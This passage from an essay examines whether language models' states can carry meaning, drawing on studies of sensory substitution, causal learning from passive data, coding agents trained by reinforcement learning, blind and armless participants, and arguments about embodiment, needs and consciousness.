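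At first, users felt a tickle on their backs. They reported that with practice they stopped noticing the tickle and became aware of things in front of the camera. According to the researchers, this happened only when users controlled the camera themselves. If the camera stayed still or someone else moved it, they felt patterns on the skin. This claim has become a standard argument for sensorimotor theories, but it rests largely on what a few trained users said. One of them, Gerard Guarniero, wrote in a 1974 account that after he learned to scan, the sensations no longer seemed to be on his back. He wrote that the things he perceived had a top and bottom and a left and right, but no depth.

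Malika Auvray and colleagues tested the claim more systematically in *There Is Something Out There* (2005). They fitted 60 people with a head-mounted camera that turned video into sound, and told them nothing about how it worked. The experimenters varied whether the sounds depended on the participants' movements, whether participants could handle an object, and whether there was anything in the background. Participants then rated seven descriptions of what might be going on, ranging from sounds unconnected to anything they did to sounds coming from an object in the space around them. They rated the descriptions again after they had a chance to interrupt the sounds by putting an obstacle in the way.

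Participants noticed a link between their movements and the sounds more often than they inferred that there was a space around them or an object in it. So people who control a signal quickly learn that their actions change it, but find it harder to infer that there is an object out there. Similarly, the learner with two buttons finds out how to produce an A without finding out what it means. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were adults who already knew about objects, and they had much less practice than Bach-y-Rita's users.

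The two studies give the critics some support, since they suggest that action helps people to take a new signal as a sign of something distal. But a person can have a state about a thing without feeling that it is "out there". A geologist reading a seismograph knows that an earthquake happened and roughly where, without feeling its presence.

### Taking one's own words for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one way a system that learns passively can go wrong when it starts to act. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. A model learns from records of an expert who has been told where the prize is and always opens the right box.

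The model predicts the expert very well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is in box 1, because the expert would not have opened it otherwise.

Now the model has to choose for itself, and nobody tells it where the prize is. It picks a box at random, as its own prediction recommends, and opens box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain of getting the prize, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The right response is to treat the choice as an intervention, which they write as do(open 1):

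P(prize in 1 | open 1) = 1, but P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½.

The first probability is correct when the expert opens the box, and the second is correct when the model opens it. The model can't learn anything from its own choice of box 1, but it can learn from what is inside.

The same mistake is easy to make in conversation. Suppose a model has learned from witnesses who are right four times out of five about whether a door is open. Asked about a door it has no information about, it writes "the door is open", and then counts its own sentence as a witness's report. Its odds that the door is open rise from even to 4 to 1 without any new information about the door. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, point out that a language model's output becomes part of its own input in this way, and compare the model to a person who can't distinguish their own actions from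 outside influences. People normally avoid the problem because the brain sends a copy of each motor command to the senses. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this copy is why people can't tickle themselves.

Marking which words are the model's own solves only part of the problem. To work out what an intervention implies, a system also needs prior knowledge of what causes what, as with the 90%. If the expert's choice had *put* the prize in the box, opening box 1 would have been a good reason to expect the prize there. Similarly, a system needs to know that pushing a door changes the door, while writing a sentence about it usually doesn't.

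This limits what can be learned from passive records, but Ortega and colleagues confine the problem to cases where the expert's choices depended on something the learner can't observe. If the records include the prize's location, treating a choice as evidence gives the same answer as treating it as an intervention. The researchers add that, in practice, observations often contain enough information to reveal the missing fact.

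### Learning to experiment by reading

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits patterns in data can't reason about actions or experiments, however well it fits the data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a system could still learn how to experiment, as a student might from a textbook that describes other people's experiments.

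The experiment used small worlds of five variables, A to E, each with a new set of causal links. An expert changed each variable in turn to find out what it affected, then had to make one of them as large as possible. A network learned to imitate the expert from recordings, without ever acting itself. In every recorded world, changing D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly.

The researchers then let the network act in worlds where E depended mainly on D. It ran its own experiments, found the link, and used it to raise E, scoring close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched several simpler strategies, including two based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any one world, the network also learned to experiment on just those five, even when that set had never appeared in training.

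They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a task described in words, it had to alter objects and pick them up to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. None of the four worked examples in the prompt used the feature that mattered in the test. Chinchilla still found that feature, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

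This works partly because passive data can contain other people's interventions. Lampinen and colleagues remark that the results in a scientific paper don't become mere observations when someone reads the paper instead of writing it. In the door example, if a log records that someone pushed the door and got an A, and the reader knows that pushes leave it open 90% of the time, the reader's probability also rises to 0.74. The pusher's only advantage is in choosing when to push, and that advantage disappears if the reader knows that the pusher decided by tossing a coin.

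Lampinen and colleagues present their results as complementing those of Ortega and colleagues. They acknowledge that their worlds were tiny, that their recordings showed an expert who experimented well, and that the networks had to act at test time to find anything new. They expect systems that also learn by acting to do better. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* goes further and claims that without interaction, a program that manipulates symbols couldn't generalize beyond its training. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned without interaction and did generalize to a causal link it had never encountered, although it had to interact to find that link. On this evidence, a system needs interaction to discover new causal facts but can learn the strategy for discovering them from recordings.

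### A slow loop through the web

Language models affect the world. People carry out plans that a chatbot suggests, other programs take its output as instructions, and some of its sentences end up on web pages. Kulveit and colleagues count all of these as actions. They think Pezzulo's group has overstated the difference between living things and language models, and that the difference is mostly one of degree. In 2023, the models lacked quick feedback on the effects of their actions. An animal acts and perceives all the time, but developers trained a new model only about once a year, and little of what the old one had caused entered the new one's training.

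They describe three ways of closing this gap, from loosest to tightest. A model's output might appear on the web and enter the training data of its successor. Developers might use conversations with a chatbot to train its next version. Or a model might keep learning continuously from its own outputs and people's replies.

The first of these is a very weak loop. Suppose a chatbot persuades a thousand people to plant tomatoes in March, the frost kills them, and a few of the gardeners complain online. A later model may learn from the complaints that March is too early. But nothing indicates to it that an earlier model gave the advice, the complaints are a tiny part of its training data, and the system that gave the advice is not the one that learns. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this when they require successive models to be similar enough to identify with one another. If the critics are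 right that a system must learn from its own actions, this loop barely qualifies.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why a tighter loop would help. They imagine a person whose only input is the feeds from dozens of security cameras, and who has to work out which figure on the screens is them. Knowing their own hair colour would narrow it down, but they could find out at once by waving a hand. This is a good example of something that is quicker to learn by acting than from a description, though here too the person has to know what a wave looks like.

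### Models that train by acting

Developers have since also used reinforcement learning to let a model's actions shape its training. They give the model a task in some environment, let it act, score the result, and adjust its weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. Training a chatbot on judges' rankings of its answers is a simple form of this, but a model that works in software gets much more feedback from its actions.

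OpenAI's May 2025 announcement of its Codex coding agent describes this kind of training. The company trained the underlying model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, where it could run tests repeatedly until they passed. Each command such a model issues changes what it receives next. If it deletes a file, the next listing of the folder is shorter, and if it breaks a function, the next test fails. The commands are the a's in the second formula, and the text the model receives in reply did not exist until it acted. For some models, this training is extensive. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as its training on text.

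Robots are a less clear case than one might expect, because a system without a body may have learned more from its own actions than one with robot arms. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, acts on the physical world when someone uses it, but it learned to control robot arms largely from thousands of hours of recordings of people operating the arms remotely. Those recordings were as fixed in advance as any text corpus. In November of that year, the company Physical Intelligence described a robot model called π\*0.6 that also learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections.

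If action is what matters, the objection holds at most for models trained only on text. Othello-GPT and the T5 model that tracked beakers were trained this way, so the objection still applies to the experiments that started this debate. It doesn't apply to the coding agents people now use, unless the critics add a further condition.

The critics also have to decide whether a system must be acting now or need only have acted in the past. Chinchilla had no history of acting, but it did act in Lampinen and colleagues' test. Cases of paralysis suggest that a history of acting is the better criterion. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022), in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, report a talk in which the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa discussed drugs that paralyse the muscles while leaving patients fully conscious and able to think. Someone in the discussion raised the example of locked-in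 patients, who have written books by blinking. These patients developed their abilities by interacting with the world, but no longer need to do so to think about it. Lisa Miracchi, another philosopher at the workshop, replied that such exceptional cases don't show that a thinker's interactions with the world are irrelevant to what thoughts are about. If a history of acting is enough for these patients, the critics need to explain why a coding agent's history doesn't count.

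A critic might object that a coding agent has acted on the wrong things. It has created, broken and repaired files, so it has the sort of history with files that critics ask for, but it has never handled a beaker or a cat. On a strict version of the view, its states could be about files but not about cats. But then people's states couldn't be about Caesar or a distant star, since nobody alive has acted on either. If the critic replies that thoughts about Caesar get their content from people's dealings with nearer things, the critic has to explain why an agent's thoughts about cats can't get theirs from its dealings with files and the people who write to it.

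## Whether a body, needs or felt experience is required

A coding agent acts on files, but it has no body or bodily needs, and no one has shown that it feels anything. Critics can accept the earlier points about signals, causes and action and still say that its states mean nothing because it lacks embodiment. People use "embodiment" to make at least three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

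One claim is that people build their concepts out of sensory and motor representations, so a system without senses and limbs has nothing to build them from. Another is that things matter to a system only if it has to keep itself alive, and that a system to which nothing matters can't mean anything. A third is that meaning requires felt experience, such as the way red looks or a burn hurts.

If meaning requires a body, needs or felt experience, and language models lack what is required, the critics could be right that the models' states have no meaning. But the reason would be that the models lack senses, needs or feelings, not that their states are a function of their input. What a person sees and the pain they feel also depend on signals. Critics who appeal to embodiment are therefore making a different argument from the input-function objection.

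### Concepts built from the senses

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave the best-known account of concepts as reused perception in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). He proposed that when someone sees, handles and eats a banana, the brain stores parts of the resulting activity, and that thinking about bananas later means partly re-running it. The concept of a banana would then include traces of yellow, sweetness and the movement of peeling. Barsalou also applied this account to abstract concepts, but that part has persuaded fewer people. According to *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, most researchers now think that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations, and that the evidence for non-sensory ones is strong in areas such as mathematics.

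If Barsalou is right about people, a text-trained model's concepts are at least very different from ours. A critic who concludes that the model has no concepts must also assume that no other kind is possible. Chalmers points out that Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

People born without a sense provide a test. If the concept of an elephant consists largely of visual memories, someone born blind must either lack most of that concept or have built it from something else.

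Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and used another 35 sighted people online as a reference group. Using cards with animals' names in Braille or print, participants ordered some of the animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers checked whether the two groups tended to put the same pairs of animals together. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how briefly and consistently the sighted participants described their piles.

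| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people differed most on colour, even though it is the easiest of the three to describe. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, colour is where they should have come closest to the sighted. Kim and her colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have feathers. But an animal's kind is a poor guide to its colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

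The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, 63% of the blind group chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of the sighted group chose the parrot. Inferring from an animal's kind occasionally worked better than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of the sighted.

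Blind participants were also better on broad groups than on individual animals. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows for size, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared how 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people understood colour. Barratt (2021) describes the three experiments in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all of the sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They drew similar distinctions about made-up objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power. When asked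 why stop signs and similar things have their colours, about half of each group cited cultural convention.

The blind participants understood why things have the colours they do, but half of them didn't produce the typical association between "banana" and "yellow". One would expect the opposite if language supplied only loose associations between words. Blind people may pick up some loose associations too. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, report that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

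*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes several studies in which words for visible things activated brain areas involved in vision, even in blind people. For example, words for large objects activate regions that normally help to process visual scenes. In people who have never seen anything, that activity can't be a replay of stored sights. Supporters of Barsalou's view often cite brain scans that show the same activity in sighted people, but those scans are therefore weaker evidence of replay than they seem.

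### Recognizing actions without the limbs

According to a similar theory about movement, people recognize an action by covertly imitating it, a process psychologists call motor simulation. Someone watching a guitarist would understand the hand movements by running the commands for them without moving, but people born without arms have no such commands to run.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. In one experiment, they watched an actress mime familiar actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors, and the experimenters measured how many video frames they needed to recognize each one. All five did as well as people with typical limbs. A harder experiment showed the actor only as a few moving dots at the major joints. Compared with the control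 group, three of the five recognized fewer arm actions than leg actions, but the other two did slightly better on arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza took how well those two did as evidence that vision alone is enough to recognize actions, even when the display is very poor.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) changed their minds about the dots in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, which added three people to the original five and compared all eight with 27 controls. The eight still recognized the mimed actions normally, but as a group they were significantly less accurate at recognizing arm actions than leg actions from dots. The researchers now think that people recognize familiar actions by sight, and that simulation helps when the view is bad.

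"Born without arms" is also a loose description of these participants. Only three of the eight had no part of either arm. One had working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders, and so could presumably simulate much of what hands do.

Such cases also don't show how most people recognize actions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* makes this point about people born with facial paralysis, some of whom recognize expressions normally. They may have developed unusually good vision to compensate, while other people do rely on simulation. But the critics' argument requires simulation to be necessary, and a few people who recognize expressions without it are enough to refute that.

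The more serious limitation is that everyone in these experiments has a body and several working senses. People born blind handle cups and hear dogs bark. Locke argued that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description but not its colour, because they can connect the word "round" with something they have touched but "white" only with other words. Kim and colleagues concede that their results on animals don't completely rule this out.

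If Locke was right, blind people's knowledge of colour is the closest human parallel to a text-trained model's situation, because they know the whole domain only through language. They know less about colour than sighted people, but they still know quite a lot. A critic can answer that their other senses have already shaped the minds they use to understand it.

No human case can settle whether thinking requires senses. Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense, including the bodily ones, since birth. He thinks such a person would very likely never develop the ability to think, but that could be because a human brain needs sensory input to develop, rather than because thinking itself requires it.

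### A thinker with no senses

Whether a language model has senses depends on what counts as a sense. Any of Chalmers's three features (outside input, rich experience and analog representation) can be missing from something we still connect with the senses. Visual imagery needs no outside input, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensor needn't use analog representation. Chalmers adopts a generous definition that requires only one of the three. Text input then counts as a sense, so the critics are wrong that language models have none. If a sense has to involve experience or analog representation, the models may well have none, and the critics' argument depends on whether thought requires senses.

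Chalmers's answer is his pure thinker, which has never had senses or even mental images. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created fully grown in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they couldn't touch. This man would know nothing of his body or surroundings but would still affirm that he existed. He isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses that he isn't using. Chalmers removes the senses entirely and imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that begins with simple sums and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

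He argues that we can conceive of such a thinker, and that whatever we can conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He finds no such reason, so he concludes that thinking doesn't require senses.

One objection is that being able to conceive of something doesn't make it possible. Before modern chemistry, people could conceive of water with no hydrogen in it. They weren't confused about the meaning of "water", yet no such water is possible, because water is H₂O. Thinking might also have a hidden nature that involves sensing.

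Chalmers anticipates this and replies that the available theories support only the weaker claims that *some* thinking depends on the senses, the body or action. He also doubts that a hidden human ingredient would matter much. If a machine met every ordinary requirement for thought but lacked the ingredient, he would still call what it did thinking. Someone could insist on calling it "schminking", but he thinks schminking would be on a par with human thought.

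He describes these arguments as quick and far from conclusive. They also depend on our being able to conceive of a pure thinker. Critics can reject that first step because they dispute whether a computer's states could be about numbers. Picturing a computer working through a proof doesn't settle whether it is thinking about prime numbers. However, rejecting the arguments doesn't give the critics an argument for their own claim that thought requires senses, and the parity reply doesn't depend on pure thinkers, since language models do receive input.

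### What text leaves out

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker would have a limited mental life. It could grasp numbers, causes and truth, and form hypotheses about what causes its thoughts. But it couldn't fully grasp concepts such as red, painful and loud, or bodily actions such as walking and dancing. It might have a mathematical concept of space but not the one that comes from perceiving space. It also couldn't single out a perceived object as "that", and it arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama or water except by description.

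Text would remedy some of this. A thinker that read newspapers could come to think about Obama much as people who have never met him do, but it still wouldn't fully grasp red. The black-and-white room in Chalmers's comparison comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has always lived there and knows every physical fact about colour. When she leaves, she gains an experience and a new concept. But Chalmers isn't sure that, if she reasons perfectly, she could then answer any new questions about red. So a language model might lack part of the concept of red without its answers ever showing it.

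Researchers have nevertheless looked for signs of such gaps. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* asked OpenAI models to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly the meaning of each of 3,611 English words involves six senses, the usual five plus the sense of the body's inner state, as in hunger or a racing heart. The models received the same instructions as human raters. GPT-3.5 takes only text, GPT-4 takes text and images, and GPT-4o also takes audio and video. The first three columns below show how closely each model's ratings followed people's, and the last shows how closely two groups of ten people agreed with each other.

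| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Inner body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

None of these models could taste or smell, yet GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored about as well as people on those two senses. GPT-4o takes more kinds of input than GPT-4, but its scores on sight were much further from people's. Additional senses don't seem to explain why the larger models did better than GPT-3.5.

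However, the last column sets the bar too low. It compares groups of ten people, while the models' scores come from a comparison with the average of all the raters, about 20 for each word. Averages over more people are steadier and so agree better. If two groups of ten correlate at *r*, a standard formula predicts that two groups of 20 would correlate at about

2r / (1 + r),

which is 0.64 for taste and 0.72 for smell. By that rough standard, GPT-4's 0.47 and 0.57 fall short of people after all. The models also tended to involve too many senses. For "teatime", people gave touch an average rating of 1.3, while GPT-4o gave it 2.9.

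Even a perfect score would leave open whether a model has sensory concepts. Rating "lemon" highly for taste requires only knowing that lemons taste strong. Someone born blind could rate "crimson" as a visual word. According to the study, a model with good linguistic reasoning might match human ratings without any grounding. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better, but knowing about taste would still differ from having tasted something.

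This evidence suggests that meaning is *thinner* in some domains for a system that lacks the relevant senses, most clearly for colour. It gives much less support to the claim that such a system's states have no meaning at all. A blind person who isn't sure what colour bananas are has no corresponding trouble with arithmetic or the capital of France. A critic who thinks that a gap in a model's concept of red deprives all its other concepts of meaning needs to explain why. But a defender of language models can't use blind people to prove that a system with no senses beyond text has meaningful states, because blind people have several other senses.

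The thinness of concepts formed without sensory experience matters more for some of the experiments that began this debate than for others. A pure thinker, with no senses, could grasp the Othello board as a structure. The concept of an empty beaker is harder to grasp this way, because the idea of a space inside a container with nothing in it may come partly from seeing and handling containers. If so, a model that tracks which beaker is empty might have only part of the human concept.

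### Goals and the need to stay alive

Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argue in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2023) that word meaning requires more than perception. They grant that language models are good at predicting which words people find similar. But people also use words to describe what they see, ask for what they want, follow instructions and change each other's minds, and a theory of word meaning has to explain how. Suppose someone says "It's stuffy in here" because they feel hot and want a window open. A model trained only on text might produce the same sentence because such sentences often follow the preceding text. Lake and Murphy thought the models of the time were tied too closely to patterns in text and had too little connection with the desires, goals and beliefs that people express. They say that word meaning "must be grounded in perception and action," a line that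 Chalmers quotes.

That is mainly a case against treating those models as theories of human word meaning. It doesn't strictly require a living body, since a system with cameras, goals and some way to act might meet its requirements.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* argues that intelligence doesn't require a body. It defines intelligence as four abilities: having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. It argues that all but prediction require grounding, because a system that only manipulates symbols has no basis for preferring one state of affairs to another and gets no feedback about the effects of its actions. But it holds that none of the four requires a physical presence in space. Its example is a language model that runs on a server, writes its own tools and tries to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent sells code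 fixes and data processing online, works out which jobs pay best and does more of those.

Lake and Murphy could accept much of this, because they also think that text patterns aren't enough and that goals matter. But the conclusion about bodies follows almost directly from the choice of four abilities that software can have, and someone who thinks physical skill is part of intelligence would reject that list. The agent in the example also relies on a human body when it needs one, because a cooperative person transfers the money and gets past websites' checks for bots.

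Enactivists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson would object that someone gave the agent its goal of earning money, and that nothing is at stake for the agent if it fails. A living thing dies unless it keeps rebuilding itself out of materials from its surroundings, so some things are good for it and others are bad. Thompson's example is bacteria that swim towards sugar. Sugar is food for them because of how they stay alive, not because of its chemistry. Enactivists call this way of relating to the world sense-making, and regard it as the origin of all meaning.

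*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* replies to views of this kind that survival is just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a complicated and changing environment, so a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment should demand as much intelligence. That may be right about intelligence, but it doesn't address the enactivists' question of whose goal it is. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has a goal that keeps it running. If its battery goes flat, the machine is unharmed and will work again when someone plugs it in, whereas a starved bacterium won't recover.

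Living things and machines do differ in this way, and if meaning depends on it, no current language model or robot has any. But this difference explains why sugar matters to a bacterium better than it explains how people can think about things that don't affect their survival, such as a dead star or the number of beakers in a story. An enactivist can say that such thoughts develop out of practices that began with needs. The critics would then have to show that a model can't get meaning from those practices by learning from the text they produced.

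Needs alone also don't seem to be enough for the sort of content at issue. Burge denied that such bacteria represent anything beyond the sugar at their own surface, although they need to eat. Many enactivists also distrust the idea of internal representations, as O'Regan and Noë do for vision, so these enactivists offer little support to critics who say that a person's internal states are about the world while a model's are not.

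### Whether meaning has to be felt

Some philosophers hold that a state is about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. John Searle defended a version of this view. On this view, someone in dreamless sleep can still believe that Paris is the capital of France, because they could wake up and think about it. But a system that could never be conscious of anything would have no beliefs, however well its internal states matched the world.

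Chalmers's pure thinkers have no sensory experience, but he imagines them as conscious beings who experience thinking and reasoning. If they are possible, thought doesn't require *sensory* experience, but it might still require consciousness. Chalmers leaves aside the separate argument that language models can't think because they aren't conscious.

It is also unclear which systems would have the relevant experiences. A model that accepts images receives each one as a string of binary numbers, and a text-only model can receive the same picture typed out, as with the grey photograph earlier. Chalmers asks why, if the first model could have sensory experience, the second could not, when the difference in processing is so small. Perhaps neither could, or perhaps images and text play different enough roles inside the two systems to matter. Chalmers tentatively prefers a third answer, that the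 text-only model might also have something like sensory experience when it processes a picture in this form.

If meaning requires felt experience and language models have none, the critics are right to deny meaning to the models. Philosophers dispute both premises, and probes can't settle either one because they detect information, not feeling.
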